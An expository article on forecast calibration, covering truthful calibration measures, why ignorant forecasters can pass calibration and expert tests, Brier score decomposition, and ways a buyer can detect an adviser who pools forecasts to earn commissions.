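*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this choice. In it, a measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. A measure that gives everyone an error of zero is truthful but useless, so the paper adds two requirements. A measure is complete if the average error of correct forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows, and sound if the average error of wrong forecasts doesn't.

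None of the calibration measures they examined had all three properties. The basic calibration error is complete and sound but far from truthful. Squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)², is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly says "50%" for a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25 no matter how many times it is flipped.

Haghtalab and colleagues also examined smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts such as 61.3% and 61.4% almost as one group. This largely solves the problem of forecasts that never repeat, but it still rewards misreporting to offset earlier calibration errors. They prove that this incentive exists for any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 100%, so it doesn't depend on some outcomes being known in advance.

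Haghtalab and colleagues calculate the smooth error on a random half of the periods, chosen by tossing a coin for each one, and average the result over all possible tosses. A repair then works less well, because the original error may count while the correction doesn't, or the other way round. In the 300-day example, the strategic forecaster can no longer reach zero, and her repair lowers her expected error by only about a quarter. They prove that under this measure an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

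### A conflict with the receiver's guarantee

The basic calibration error's great advantage for a receiver is that it limits his regret. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be even nearly truthful if it both limits the regret of every possible receiver and gives a small error to someone who says "50%" for fair coin tosses.

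An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the chance that the asset pays starts at 50%, then rises slightly after each payment and falls slightly after each failure, with each step half the size of the one before. Even combined, the later steps are too small to undo an earlier one. So every forecast made just before a payment is slightly below the final probability, and every forecast made just before a failure is slightly above it.

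If the forecaster is honest, a buyer whose price happens to equal that final probability buys before every failure and never before a payment, losing about 0.25 per period. A measure that covers every buyer's regret has to count this against the forecaster. She would score much better by rounding every forecast to 50%, which hides what she knows but leaves no buyer with much regret.

Nobody could have identified that buyer in advance, and the example depends on differences too small to matter in practice. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if a little random noise shifts each true probability before the forecaster sees it. They also construct a measure that limits every receiver's regret and, for independent events, is truthful up to a constant factor.

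### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound for independent events, provided the forecaster makes all her forecasts before she sees any outcome. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, and we calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off q between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below q and those at or above it.
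2. In each bin, add up the surprises (outcome minus forecast) and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all cut-offs from 0 to 1.

In symbols, with forecasts f and outcomes y:

two-bin error = average over q of { [sum of (y − f) where f < q]² + [sum of (y − f) where f ≥ q]² } / T²

There is no need to try every cut-off, because the bins change only when q passes one of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the second and fourth events happen. Her surprises are −0.2, +0.6, −0.6 and +0.2, which gives:

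| Cut-off between | Total surprise below | Total surprise above | Sum of squares | Share of cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% and 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 40% and 60% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| 60% and 80% | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 80% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average sum of squares is 0.2 × (0.08 + 0.32 + 0.08) = 0.096. Dividing by 4² gives a two-bin error of 0.006. The measure uses squares, so its values are much smaller than those of the basic calibration error, which is 0.4 for the same four forecasts.

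A single bin would check only whether the forecasts are right on average, so a forecaster who said "80%" in every 20% case and "20%" in every 80% case could pass if the two kinds were equally common. Using two bins, with any cut-off between 20% and 80%, would expose her. The cut-off also needs to vary, because errors in opposite directions could cancel if they fell on the same side of a fixed cut-off.

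### Why honest forecasts can't be beaten

Each surprise is the sum of luck, which is the outcome minus the true probability, and bias, which is the true probability minus the forecast. The forecaster controls only the bias.

Within a bin, the luck averages out to zero, so the expected square of the total surprise is the variance of the total luck plus the square of the total bias. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) For one event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). When events are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their separate variances. Adding the two bins together gives:

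expected two-bin error = squared biases, averaged over q and divided by T² + [sum of p(1 − p) over all cases] / T²

The second term includes every case once, whichever bin it is in, so she can't reduce the contribution of luck by moving cases between bins. She can change only the first term, and honest forecasts make it zero.

If the true probabilities in the example were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the second term would be (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16)/16 = 0.05. An honest forecaster should expect an error of that size, so she was lucky to get 0.006.

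This argument fails for the usual squared version of the binned calibration error, because that version also divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin. Chance then adds a similar amount to the error for every bin, however many cases it holds, so ten bins add about ten times as much as one. A forecaster can therefore cut her expected error by moving all her cases into a single bin.

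A receiver who prefers ten bins can still use a truthful error measure. Hartline and colleagues suggest sorting the forecasts and putting the same number in each bin, breaking ties at random. Because the bins are then always the same size, the forecaster gains nothing by moving cases between them.

With 100 cases and true probabilities spread evenly from 1/3 to 2/3, the expected errors under the two measures are:

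| Forecasts | Basic calibration error | Two-bin error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.48 | 0.0024 |
| Always 50% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Always 55% | 0.06 | 0.0050 |

The two-bin error ranks them correctly, although an honest forecaster's error is only slightly lower than that of one who always says "50%". The gap exists only because the mix of cases is random. If the forecaster knows exactly which cases she has and reports their exact average for every case, her biases cancel and she ties with an honest forecaster. In the four-case example, saying "50%" every time has an expected error of 0.05, the same as honest forecasting.

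### What the two-bin error needs and what it misses

The proof works only for independent events because it adds up their variances. Suppose one storm system will bring rain to two towns or to neither, with a 50% chance of each. The honest forecast is 50% for each town, which always puts both in the same bin, where their deviations from the forecast add up. A forecaster would lower her expected error by about a fifth by forecasting 21% for one town and 79% for the other, because the cut-off between bins would then often separate them. Loan defaults in a single recession could create the same incentive.

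The two-bin error also changes smoothly as forecasts change, which weakens the protection it gives a receiver. Suppose a forecaster says "50.1%" when she knows the asset will fail and "49.9%" when she knows it will pay, each half the time. A buyer who trusts her and can buy at 0.50 buys only failures and loses 0.25 per period. Her basic calibration error is 0.5, which is easy to notice. But only one cut-off in 500 falls between her two numbers, so her two-bin error is about 0.00025. An honest forecaster of fair coin tosses should expect the same error after 1,000 cases. A receiver who uses the two-bin error would do well to check the basic error for frequently used numbers too.

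### When outcomes arrive one at a time

Most forecasters, like the adviser and the weather forecaster, learn from events as they go. The variance argument then fails, because the forecaster already knows how earlier outcomes differed from her forecasts and can put the next case in a bin where it will help offset the difference. Hartline and colleagues left open whether some other measure could be exactly truthful in this setting.

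In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be truthful, even when the events are independent. They begin with a simplified argument for measures that ignore the order of the periods.

Suppose a forecaster predicts n fair coin tosses, followed by n events that are certain to happen. The honest forecasts are 50% for heads on each toss and 100% for each certain event. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss comes up tails. Her honest record then looks badly calibrated, because heads never came up when she forecast 50%.

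A strategic forecaster is honest except after n tails, when she keeps saying "50%" for the certain events. Half of her 2n forecasts of "50%" are then followed by a success, so she looks perfectly calibrated. If the record is long enough, a measure that can distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones should give her a lower error than the honest forecaster. Their errors are the same in all other situations, so her expected error is lower. With n = 10, she would need to lie in only one record out of 1,024.

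Gokul and colleagues compare two kinds of record to cover measures that depend on the order of the entries. In the first, the forecaster says "50%" every time and the outcomes are fair coin tosses, so she is calibrated. In the second, she says "50%" whenever the event will not happen and "100%" whenever it will, so she is miscalibrated. If the measure is complete and sound, the second kind has a higher expected error once the record is long enough.

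They then turn the first kind of record into the second, one period at a time. Since the expected error is higher at the end than at the start, it must rise in at least one step, where the only change is that "100%" replaces "50%" before an event that happens. So after some earlier history, "50%" must give a lower expected error than "100%", even though the event is certain.

The last step is to build a forecasting problem in which this history can occur. In this problem, the earlier periods have the probabilities the history requires, the event in the chosen period is certain, and the later periods are fair coin tosses. A forecaster who misreports only after this history has a lower expected error than one who is always honest. Gokul and colleagues note that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved closely related results under slightly different definitions.

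Exact truthfulness conflicts even with weaker requirements. Suppose an event has a 75% chance every day, and one forecaster correctly says "75%" while another wrongly says "50%". Gokul and colleagues show that under any measure that is truthful for all sequences of events, including dependent ones, the first forecaster's expected error is at least a third of the second's, no matter how long the record is. The first forecaster's error therefore can't shrink to zero unless the second's does too.

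### How close a measure can get

The incentive to lie in these proofs can be tiny because it comes from very rare histories. Gokul and colleagues use two steps to build an error measure that almost removes it.

The measure starts with the smooth calibration error and subtracts an allowance for bad luck of 1/T^α, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. Anything below zero counts as zero. On a long record, an honest forecaster almost always stays within the allowance and scores zero, so she has no error to reduce by misreporting. The measure then adds a small multiple of the squared error, which every forecaster incurs and which honest forecasts minimise. Without this term, a strategic forecaster's expected error could be many times smaller than an honest forecaster's when both are close to zero.

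Under the resulting measure, an honest forecaster's expected error on a long record is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest that any strategy can achieve. This factor approaches 1 very quickly as T grows. Little improvement is possible, because Gokul and colleagues also prove that under any complete and sound measure, the gain from lying eventually exceeds a constant times cᵀ for every c below 1, such as 0.99.

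A forecaster with a stake in the decision can exploit the allowance just as she can exploit the tolerance in a pass-or-fail test. With α = 1/4 and 10,000 periods, the allowance is 0.1, which is enough for the adviser to say "60%" every time. The squared-error term would hardly deter her, because its weight is also only 0.1. Her average squared error would be 0.26, compared with 0.16 for honest forecasts of 80% and 20%, so the difference of 0.10 would add just 0.01 to her score.

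### A truthful measure and a commission

A truthful error measure removes the incentive to misreport that comes from the score, but not the one that comes from a sale. The adviser's best calibrated forecasts, "60%" and "20%", show how little the score can offset a commission.

Suppose she assesses 1,000 independent cases in advance, each equally likely to be an 80% case or a 20% case, and the buyer uses the two-bin error. Her expected results are:

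| Forecasts | Two-bin error | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (honest) | 0.00016 | 500 |
| 60% or 20% (pooled) | 0.00022 | 750 |

Honest reporting scores better, as it should, but only by 0.00006, while pooling brings her 250 more commissions. If she looks through all 1,000 cases before announcing anything, she can balance the two kinds almost exactly, and the difference nearly disappears.

The buyer could try charging the adviser for each unit of error. For the difference of 0.00006 in error to outweigh 250 commissions, the charge would have to be about 250/0.00006, or 4.2 million commissions per unit. But because outcomes are partly luck, even an honest adviser has an expected error of 0.00016. She would expect to pay about 670 commissions in charges, which is more than the 500 she would earn.

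## Checking whether the forecaster knows anything

In the examples so far, the adviser could always tell an 80% case from a 20% case. A buyer who sees only a calibrated record can't be sure of that, because an adviser can also pass by announcing the average every time, as long as she knows the average and it holds steady.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can bring her calibration error as close to zero as she likes in the long run, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. She needs no theory of the events and no earlier data.

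### Why she has to randomise

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of someone who controls the weather, hears each forecast first, and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no others, so every group is off by at least 50 points and the calibration error never falls below 0.5. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but for any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, some sequence of outcomes would produce an error this large.

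If the forecaster randomises, an opponent may know the probability of each forecast but not which one she will draw. Pomatto gives a simple method with two forecasts, 25% and 75%. She passes the coarse test if it rains on at most half of her "25%" days and at least half of her "75%" days. She keeps two running totals, the excess and the deficit. The excess is the number of wet "25%" days minus half of all "25%" days. The deficit is half of all "75%" days minus the number of wet "75%" days.

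If the deficit is zero or negative, she says "75%". Otherwise, if the excess is zero or negative, she says "25%". If both are positive, she says "25%" with probability deficit / (excess + deficit), and "75%" the rest of the time.

Suppose the excess is 2 and the deficit is 1, so the sum of their squares is 5. She says "25%" with probability 1/3. This is what happens to the sum of squares:

| Weather | If she says "25%" (1/3) | If she says "75%" (2/3) | Average |
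|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.5² + 1² = 7.25 | 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 | 5.25 |
| Dry | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 2² + 1.5² = 6.25 | 5.25 |

The average is the same whatever the weather, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing it. The sum of the squares of the positive totals grows by at most 0.25 a day on average. After 10,000 days that sum averages at most 2,500, so neither total is likely to be far above 50 days, or 0.5% of the record.

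### The proof from game theory

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that covers finer forecasts. It concerns a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker that lasts, say, 1,000 days. Each day the rainmaker chooses rain or dry weather, and the forecaster chooses one of ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. Both remember everything that has happened, but neither sees the other's choice for that day before making their own. The forecaster wants a low calibration error and the rainmaker wants a high one, so the game is zero-sum.

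Suppose first that she knows his strategy, including the odds of any coins he tosses. She can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of her ten numbers. Rounding adds at most 0.05 to her error. With N numbers and T days, luck adds at most ½√(N/T) on average, which is also 0.05 here. Her expected error is therefore at most 0.1.

The forecaster doesn't actually know the rainmaker's strategy. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to any zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise. If a player could keep her expected loss within some limit whenever she knew her opponent's strategy in advance, then she has a single randomised strategy that keeps it within that limit whatever he does. So there is a way of forecasting that has an expected error of at most 0.1 against every rainmaker, and therefore on every sequence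 of wet and dry days.

Randomising makes this step valid. Without it, the step would be a fallacy, which Hart compares to arguing that because every child has a mother, some woman must be the mother of all children. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. She could always win if she knew what the other player would show, but no fixed choice wins against both heads and tails. If she tosses her coin, she wins half the time against anyone. She could not be sure of doing better against a player who tossed his coin, even if she knew he was tossing it.

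The fixed list of forecasts keeps the number of strategies finite. In general, an error of 1/N takes N³ days, so an error of 0.01 takes a million. (Hart reports that journals turned Foster and Vohra's paper down because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.)

A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem. By the minimax theorem, an ignorant forecaster can keep their expected error no higher than the worst expected error of an informed forecaster who rounds to the same numbers. If the tolerance allows for that worst case, it also allows for the ignorant forecaster's expected error.

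### Harder tests

A receiver could also check calibration on subsets of days. In an example from Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, two dry days are followed by two wet ones, over and over. A forecaster who always says "50%" is calibrated overall, and also on odd days alone or even days alone. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking only the days that follow two dry ones would expose her.

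*Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows that a forecaster who knows the list of checks can pass them all on every sequence of outcomes, even if the list includes every check a computer could carry out. If the inspector picks a check at random and keeps it secret, the forecaster can still pass with probability one, provided she knows how likely each check is to be picked.

Other tests share this problem. Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) shows that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and is unlikely to reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with essentially the same probability, whatever happens. The proof has the same two steps as Hart's and depends on the test being designed to pass true experts. Because of that design, the forecaster could pass by announcing the true probabilities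 if she knew the process. A version of the minimax theorem then provides a strategy that works without that knowledge. Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that compares forecasts with outcomes, even one with no deadline.

The strategies that let an ignorant forecaster pass a test can be very hard to compute. The 2011 survey describes a quick test that she could pass only if she could also factor large numbers, which is thought to be so difficult that many encryption systems rely on that difficulty. She can pass an ordinary calibration test with little computation, because Pomatto's method needs only two running totals and a source of random numbers.

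### Tests that can catch an ignorant forecaster

*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test that passes true experts and catches ignorant ones must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. In Pomatto's example, an expert who hasn't seen any swans announces a theory that gives the chance that the next swan is white after every possible history. The tester then picks a number n large enough that, under the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a black one turns up later. He rejects the theory only if this happens.

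An expert with the true theory has less than a 5% chance of rejection. An ignorant forecaster might draw a theory at random from a list. But if the first black swan arrives later than the largest n for any theory on her list, the tester rejects her whichever theory she drew. So for any such list, there are some sequences on which she is certain to fail.

Those sequences may never occur in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a stronger test of this kind in *A nonmanipulable test*, but they point out a limit on all tests that are fair to experts. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can make herself almost certain to pass if one of them generates the data. The receiver also needs the whole theory in advance, but a client with old forecasts has no record of what the adviser would have said if events had gone differently.

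A receiver can rely on the track record alone if he is willing to reject some true experts. A buyer who is sure that the asset's chance is always 80% or 20% can reject anyone who keeps saying "50%", as well as the adviser who says "60%". If he is wrong about the asset, he will also reject honest experts. Some tests use only the record, catch ignorant forecasters, and fail true experts for only a "small" set of processes. "Small" is a topological term here and doesn't mean that those processes are unlikely.

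Even a correct assumption about the process may not be enough to tell whether a forecaster knows anything. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) studies processes in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. For these processes, a test can distinguish informed experts from uninformed ones with an infinite record, but not with any finite one.

### Comparing several forecasters

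It is much easier to check whether a forecaster knows anything when there is a second forecaster to compare against. The 2011 survey describes a test by the economists Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. Suppose an honest adviser says "80%" or "20%" about the asset while an ignorant one always says "50%". Each is calibrated when judged alone. But when the honest adviser says "80%", the asset pays 80% of the time, so the ignorant adviser's forecast is 30 points too low in those periods, and only the honest adviser passes the joint test.

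The same test can catch an adviser who knows the true chances and pools them. Suppose two advisers both say "60%" in every 80% case and toss a coin in every 20% case to choose between "60%" and "20%". If they toss separate coins, their joint record should look like this:

| First adviser | Second adviser | Share of periods | How often the asset pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5/8 | 68% |
| 60% | 20% | 1/8 | 20% |
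| 20% | 60% | 1/8 | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 1/8 | 20% |

Whenever the two forecasters disagree, the one who said "60%" is 40 points too high, so both fail the test. If they use the same software or agree to use the same coin flips, they never disagree and both pass.

Another test compares how much probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the ten-day example near the start, the honest forecasts gave the observed weather a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067, while a constant 50% gave it 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. The honest forecaster's probability is about seven times higher, and this ratio tends to multiply as the record grows. The survey reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that if one of two forecasters is informed, a test of this type can identify which one within a fixed time. It also describes another result showing that if neither is informed, both can pass as experts.

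Comparison is harder when the receiver sees only the results of the choices he made. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) considers a government whose decisions have visible consequences and an opposition whose proposals are never tried. A scoring rule can identify the better informed side in the long run if both announce their choices at the same time, but no such rule works in general if one responds to the other. A government that tries to win the comparison may also choose badly. With two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better informed side can guarantee more than half the best achievable welfare, and choosing at random already achieves half.

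### What ignorance costs the sender

*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the testing literature doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. We can calculate how much a sender paid on commission gains from her own knowledge.

Jain and Perchet do this for two settings. In both, the receiver always follows the forecasts, and the forecaster must keep her long-run calibration error within a small tolerance. In the first setting, an opponent chooses the outcomes to keep her earnings low. They prove in Theorem 2 that she can still guarantee the convex envelope of her indirect utility, evaluated at the observed frequency of the event and allowing for rounding. This envelope is shaped like a string pulled tight underneath the graph, whereas the informed sender's concave envelope runs over the top.

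For the adviser selling at 0.60, the string stays at zero up to 60%, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100%. If the asset pays 80% of the time, the string's height is one half, so she is guaranteed sales in only half of all periods. The opponent could make the asset pay just under 60% of the time in half of the periods and every time in the other half. Calibrated forecasts would then produce sales only in the periods when the asset always pays.

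In the second setting, the outcomes follow a Markov chain that she doesn't know, so the chance of each outcome depends only on the last few outcomes. She can guarantee what she would earn by announcing the long-run average every time, again allowing for rounding (Proposition 1). The average settles down, so the bad stretches that an opponent could arrange don't last. If the asset pays 80% of the time, she sells in every period. She doesn't need to know in advance that the outcomes follow a Markov chain, because the same strategy still gives her the first guarantee if they don't.

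The asset in the main example pays half the time. The table compares what an ignorant adviser can guarantee at different prices with the most that a knowledgeable one can earn, as a share of periods with a sale:

| Price | Ignorant, outcomes chosen by an opponent | Ignorant, unknown Markov chain | Knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
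| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The figures for the ignorant adviser are minimums, because she could do better by working out the rule from past payments. But last period's result represents research that she hasn't done. Without that research, her honest forecast is always 50%, and no other forecast is a contraction of that. She can't regularly say "60%" and stay calibrated, so she sells nothing at a price of 0.60.

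At 0.40, a knowledgeable adviser earns no more than an ignorant one, because the buyer would buy even without advice. Knowledge also adds little to the earnings of the platform that profits from vagueness. With the weights used earlier, an ignorant platform that always says "50%" earns 88% as much as a knowledgeable one that pools its forecasts.

At 0.60, a buyer who switched from the ignorant adviser to the knowledgeable one would go from never buying to buying in three periods out of four. Both advisers would have calibrated records, and he would gain nothing on average from either. The knowledgeable adviser's information could have earned him 0.10 per period, but she uses it only to choose which bad cases to mix with the good ones.

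Her forecasts show that she knows something. In a steady process, nobody without information about individual cases could keep saying "60%" and "20%" and be right about both. The evidence is how she separates the cases, which calibration alone doesn't show. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, likewise look for expertise in refinement, since a forecaster can guarantee calibration without any expertise. But even a refined record shows only the knowledge she chose to use, so her record doesn't show that she could have said "80%".

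## Measuring what the forecasts leave out

The honest, pooled and constant forecasts of the adviser's asset all have a calibration error of zero, so a buyer needs another measure to tell them apart. The usual choice is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where lower is better. When the adviser says "80%", she scores 0.04 if the asset pays and 0.64 if it doesn't. If it pays 80% of the time, her average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

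### The Brier score in two parts

Take all the periods in which she announced a number f, and let r be the fraction of them in which the asset paid. Her average squared error in that group is:

(f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first part is the error in the number she announced. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which is highest when half the periods in the group end in payment and half don't. If we average both parts over all her groups, weighting each group by its size, we get:

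Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score squares each gap, while the calibration error used so far takes its plain size. The refinement score can be confusing at first, because more refined forecasts have a lower one. For the asset, the long-run scores are:

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (honest) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
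| 60% or 20% (pooled) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 60% or 40%, equally often | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always 80% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The forecaster who says "100%" or "0%" would fail a strict calibration test, yet she has a better Brier score than the pooling adviser. She exaggerates, but she sorts the periods exactly as the honest forecaster does, and only the sorting affects refinement. Someone who said "20%" in every 80% period and "80%" in every 20% period would also have a refinement score of 0.16, but a much worse Brier score of 0.52.

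Weather forecasters often use a three-part version, which Murphy introduced in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In this version, the score is uncertainty minus resolution plus the calibration score, which meteorologists call reliability. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always announces the overall frequency. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall one. The asset's uncertainty is 0.25. Honest forecasts have a resolution of 0.09 and the pooled ones 0.03, so by this measure pooling removes two thirds of the information.

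*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to calculate these parts from a real record. We calculate the Brier score three times: for the forecasts as announced, for the same forecasts with each number replaced by how often the event happened when that number was announced, and for a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. For the forecaster who says "100%" or "0%", the three scores are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.25. Her reliability is the first minus the second, 0.04, and her resolution is the third minus the second, 0.09.

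Pooling raises the adviser's score by 0.06, which is also the average squared difference between what she announces and what she believes. Tasche's *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) discusses a similar quantity for machine-learning classifiers, called grouping loss. It is the gap between the information available and the information the forecasts use, and Tasche warns that people who train and calibrate classifiers can easily overlook it.

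### Other scores, and the buyer's own profit

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing her honest forecast. If the true probability is p and she announces f, her expected squared error is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. If an event has an 80% probability, an honest forecaster would average a difference of 0.32, but one who said 100% would average only 0.20.

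The choice among proper rules doesn't change the conclusion about pooling. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score, for which honesty is the only best choice, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and that a more refined forecaster does better on the refinement part under all of these rules. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The honest forecasts score 0.50, the pooled ones 0.63 and the constant 50% 0.69.

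The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher when neither one's announcements are a contraction of the other's. In an example from Foster and Hart, one forecaster says "80%" five times and "20%" five times. Another says "50%" six times, "100%" twice and "0%" twice. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (lower is better). The first has a slightly better spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(f² + (1 − f)²), where f is the forecast.

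A receiver who knows what he will use the forecasts for doesn't have to choose a scoring rule, because he can score them by his own results. Foster and Hart point out that any decision produces a proper scoring rule, and that the calibration part of the score is exactly the receiver's regret. A buyer with perfect foresight would gain 0.20 per period at a price of 0.60. Honest forecasts leave the buyer 0.10 short of that. The pooled forecasts leave him 0.20 short, and none of that shortfall is regret. If the adviser says "80%" every time, the buyer is 0.30 short, of which 0.10 is regret.

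This score covers only his own decision, so the buyer at 0.10, who always buys, would give honest forecasts and a constant forecast of 50% the same score.

### Why a score needs a benchmark

We know the pooling adviser's 0.22 is poor only because we know she could have scored 0.16. Suppose a second adviser has weaker research and can only sort the periods into those with a 60% chance of payment and those with a 20% chance. She reports everything she finds, and her Brier score is also 0.22. Both advisers announce each number equally often, and payment is equally likely after a given number from either of them. If the cases are independent, their records have the same statistical properties, so we can't use any score calculated from forecasts and outcomes to distinguish the adviser who withholds information from the one who knows less.

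A perfect score of zero isn't a useful benchmark, because most events are partly unpredictable. Foster and Hart note that if every day independently has a 50% chance of rain, nobody's refinement score can stay much below 0.25. In a desert where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster can score 0.0475 by saying "5%" every day. That is far better than the honest adviser's 0.16, although the desert forecaster knows nothing about any particular day. The receiver can see this from her resolution, which is zero, but can't tell from it how much better a well-informed forecaster could have done.

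So he needs some outside evidence of what it was possible to know.

### Splitting the record by known facts

The receiver may be able to observe something that the forecaster knew. In the asset example, he could split her forecasts by whether the asset paid last period. Over 1,000 periods, the pooled record would look roughly like this:

| Announcement | Last period | Periods | Times the asset pays | Observed frequency |
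|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Asset paid | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 60% | Asset did not pay | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 20% | Asset did not pay | 250 | 50 | 20% |

The "60%" forecasts are right on average but 20 points too low in one group and 40 points too high in the other. Checking each announced number separately within each group is called calibration within groups. Computer scientists call a demanding version of it multicalibration. An honest adviser who knew last period's result would pass this check, because Dawid's theorem covers any selection of periods based on what she knew.

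The split also shows how much she left out. It lowers the refinement score from 0.22 to 0.16, so last period's result accounts for the whole loss of 0.06. Foster and Hart prove that splitting groups can never raise the refinement score. Even splits by irrelevant facts lower it a little by chance. If the receiver split these 1,000 forecasts by a coin toss, he should expect a drop of about 0.0004. If he kept splitting until every group held a single period, the score would fall to zero and he would have learned nothing. He should therefore choose the facts before he looks at the outcomes, and choose only a few, since ten yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 possible groups, more than the number of forecasts.

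He also needs to know when the adviser learned each fact. If she learned last period's result only after making her forecast, the same table would show that she was uninformed, not that she withheld anything.

This check works only for information the evaluator can see. An adviser who knows which facts the evaluator will use to group the forecasts can mix good and bad cases within each group and still pass. Suppose that after a period without payment, a quarter of cases have an 80% chance of payment and the rest have none, for an average of 20%. With honest forecasts, the adviser would sell the asset in a quarter of those periods. If she instead adds one hopeless case for every three good ones and forecasts 60% for them all, she sells in a third of those periods, and her forecasts still pass when the evaluator splits them by last period's result.

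An auditor may see more than the buyer could, because he can look at the adviser's notes or internal estimates after the event. Such estimates sometimes come to light. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected people to read it as "not too good".

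An auditor who has the adviser's internal estimates can group her announced forecasts by them. If she announced "60%" both for cases she privately rated at 80% and for cases she rated at 20%, and the asset paid off 80% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, he has evidence that she had information her forecasts left out and that it was good. This doesn't help the buyer when he has to decide, and an adviser who expects an audit may stop recording her estimates.

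### Comparing rivals on the same events

A second forecaster can also supply the benchmark for measuring how much the adviser leaves out. Rivals have already been used to test whether a forecaster knows anything at all. If an honest rival with the same research scores 0.16 on the periods for which the adviser scores 0.22, the buyer can measure the gap without seeing any of the research.

He should score both forecasters on the same events. If the cases are independent, the gap of 0.06 would typically reach two standard errors after about 50 shared periods, because much of the luck affects both and cancels out. If he scored them on separate sets of events, he would need about 90 periods for each and would have to assume the two sets were equally hard to predict.

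This comparison works only if the rival is good. The pooling adviser looks like an expert beside someone who always says "50%" and scores 0.25. A rival who earns the same commission has the same reason to pool. Even if a rival scores much better, that shows only that the information existed, not that the adviser had it.

Two advisers who both pool can still reveal more together than either does alone. By DeGroot and Fienberg's condition, a second forecaster is redundant when, once we know the first one's forecast, the frequency of the event doesn't depend on the second one's. Two advisers who toss separate coins when the chance of a payoff is 20% don't meet this condition because, as we saw, the asset pays 68% of the time when both say "60%" and 20% of the time otherwise.

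A buyer who reads the two forecasts as a pair gets a refinement score of 0.196. He buys only when both forecasts are 60%, and gains 0.05 per period, half the value of honest advice. A third adviser who flips her own coin would raise his gain to 0.075, but if all the advisers use the same coin flip, he gains nothing.

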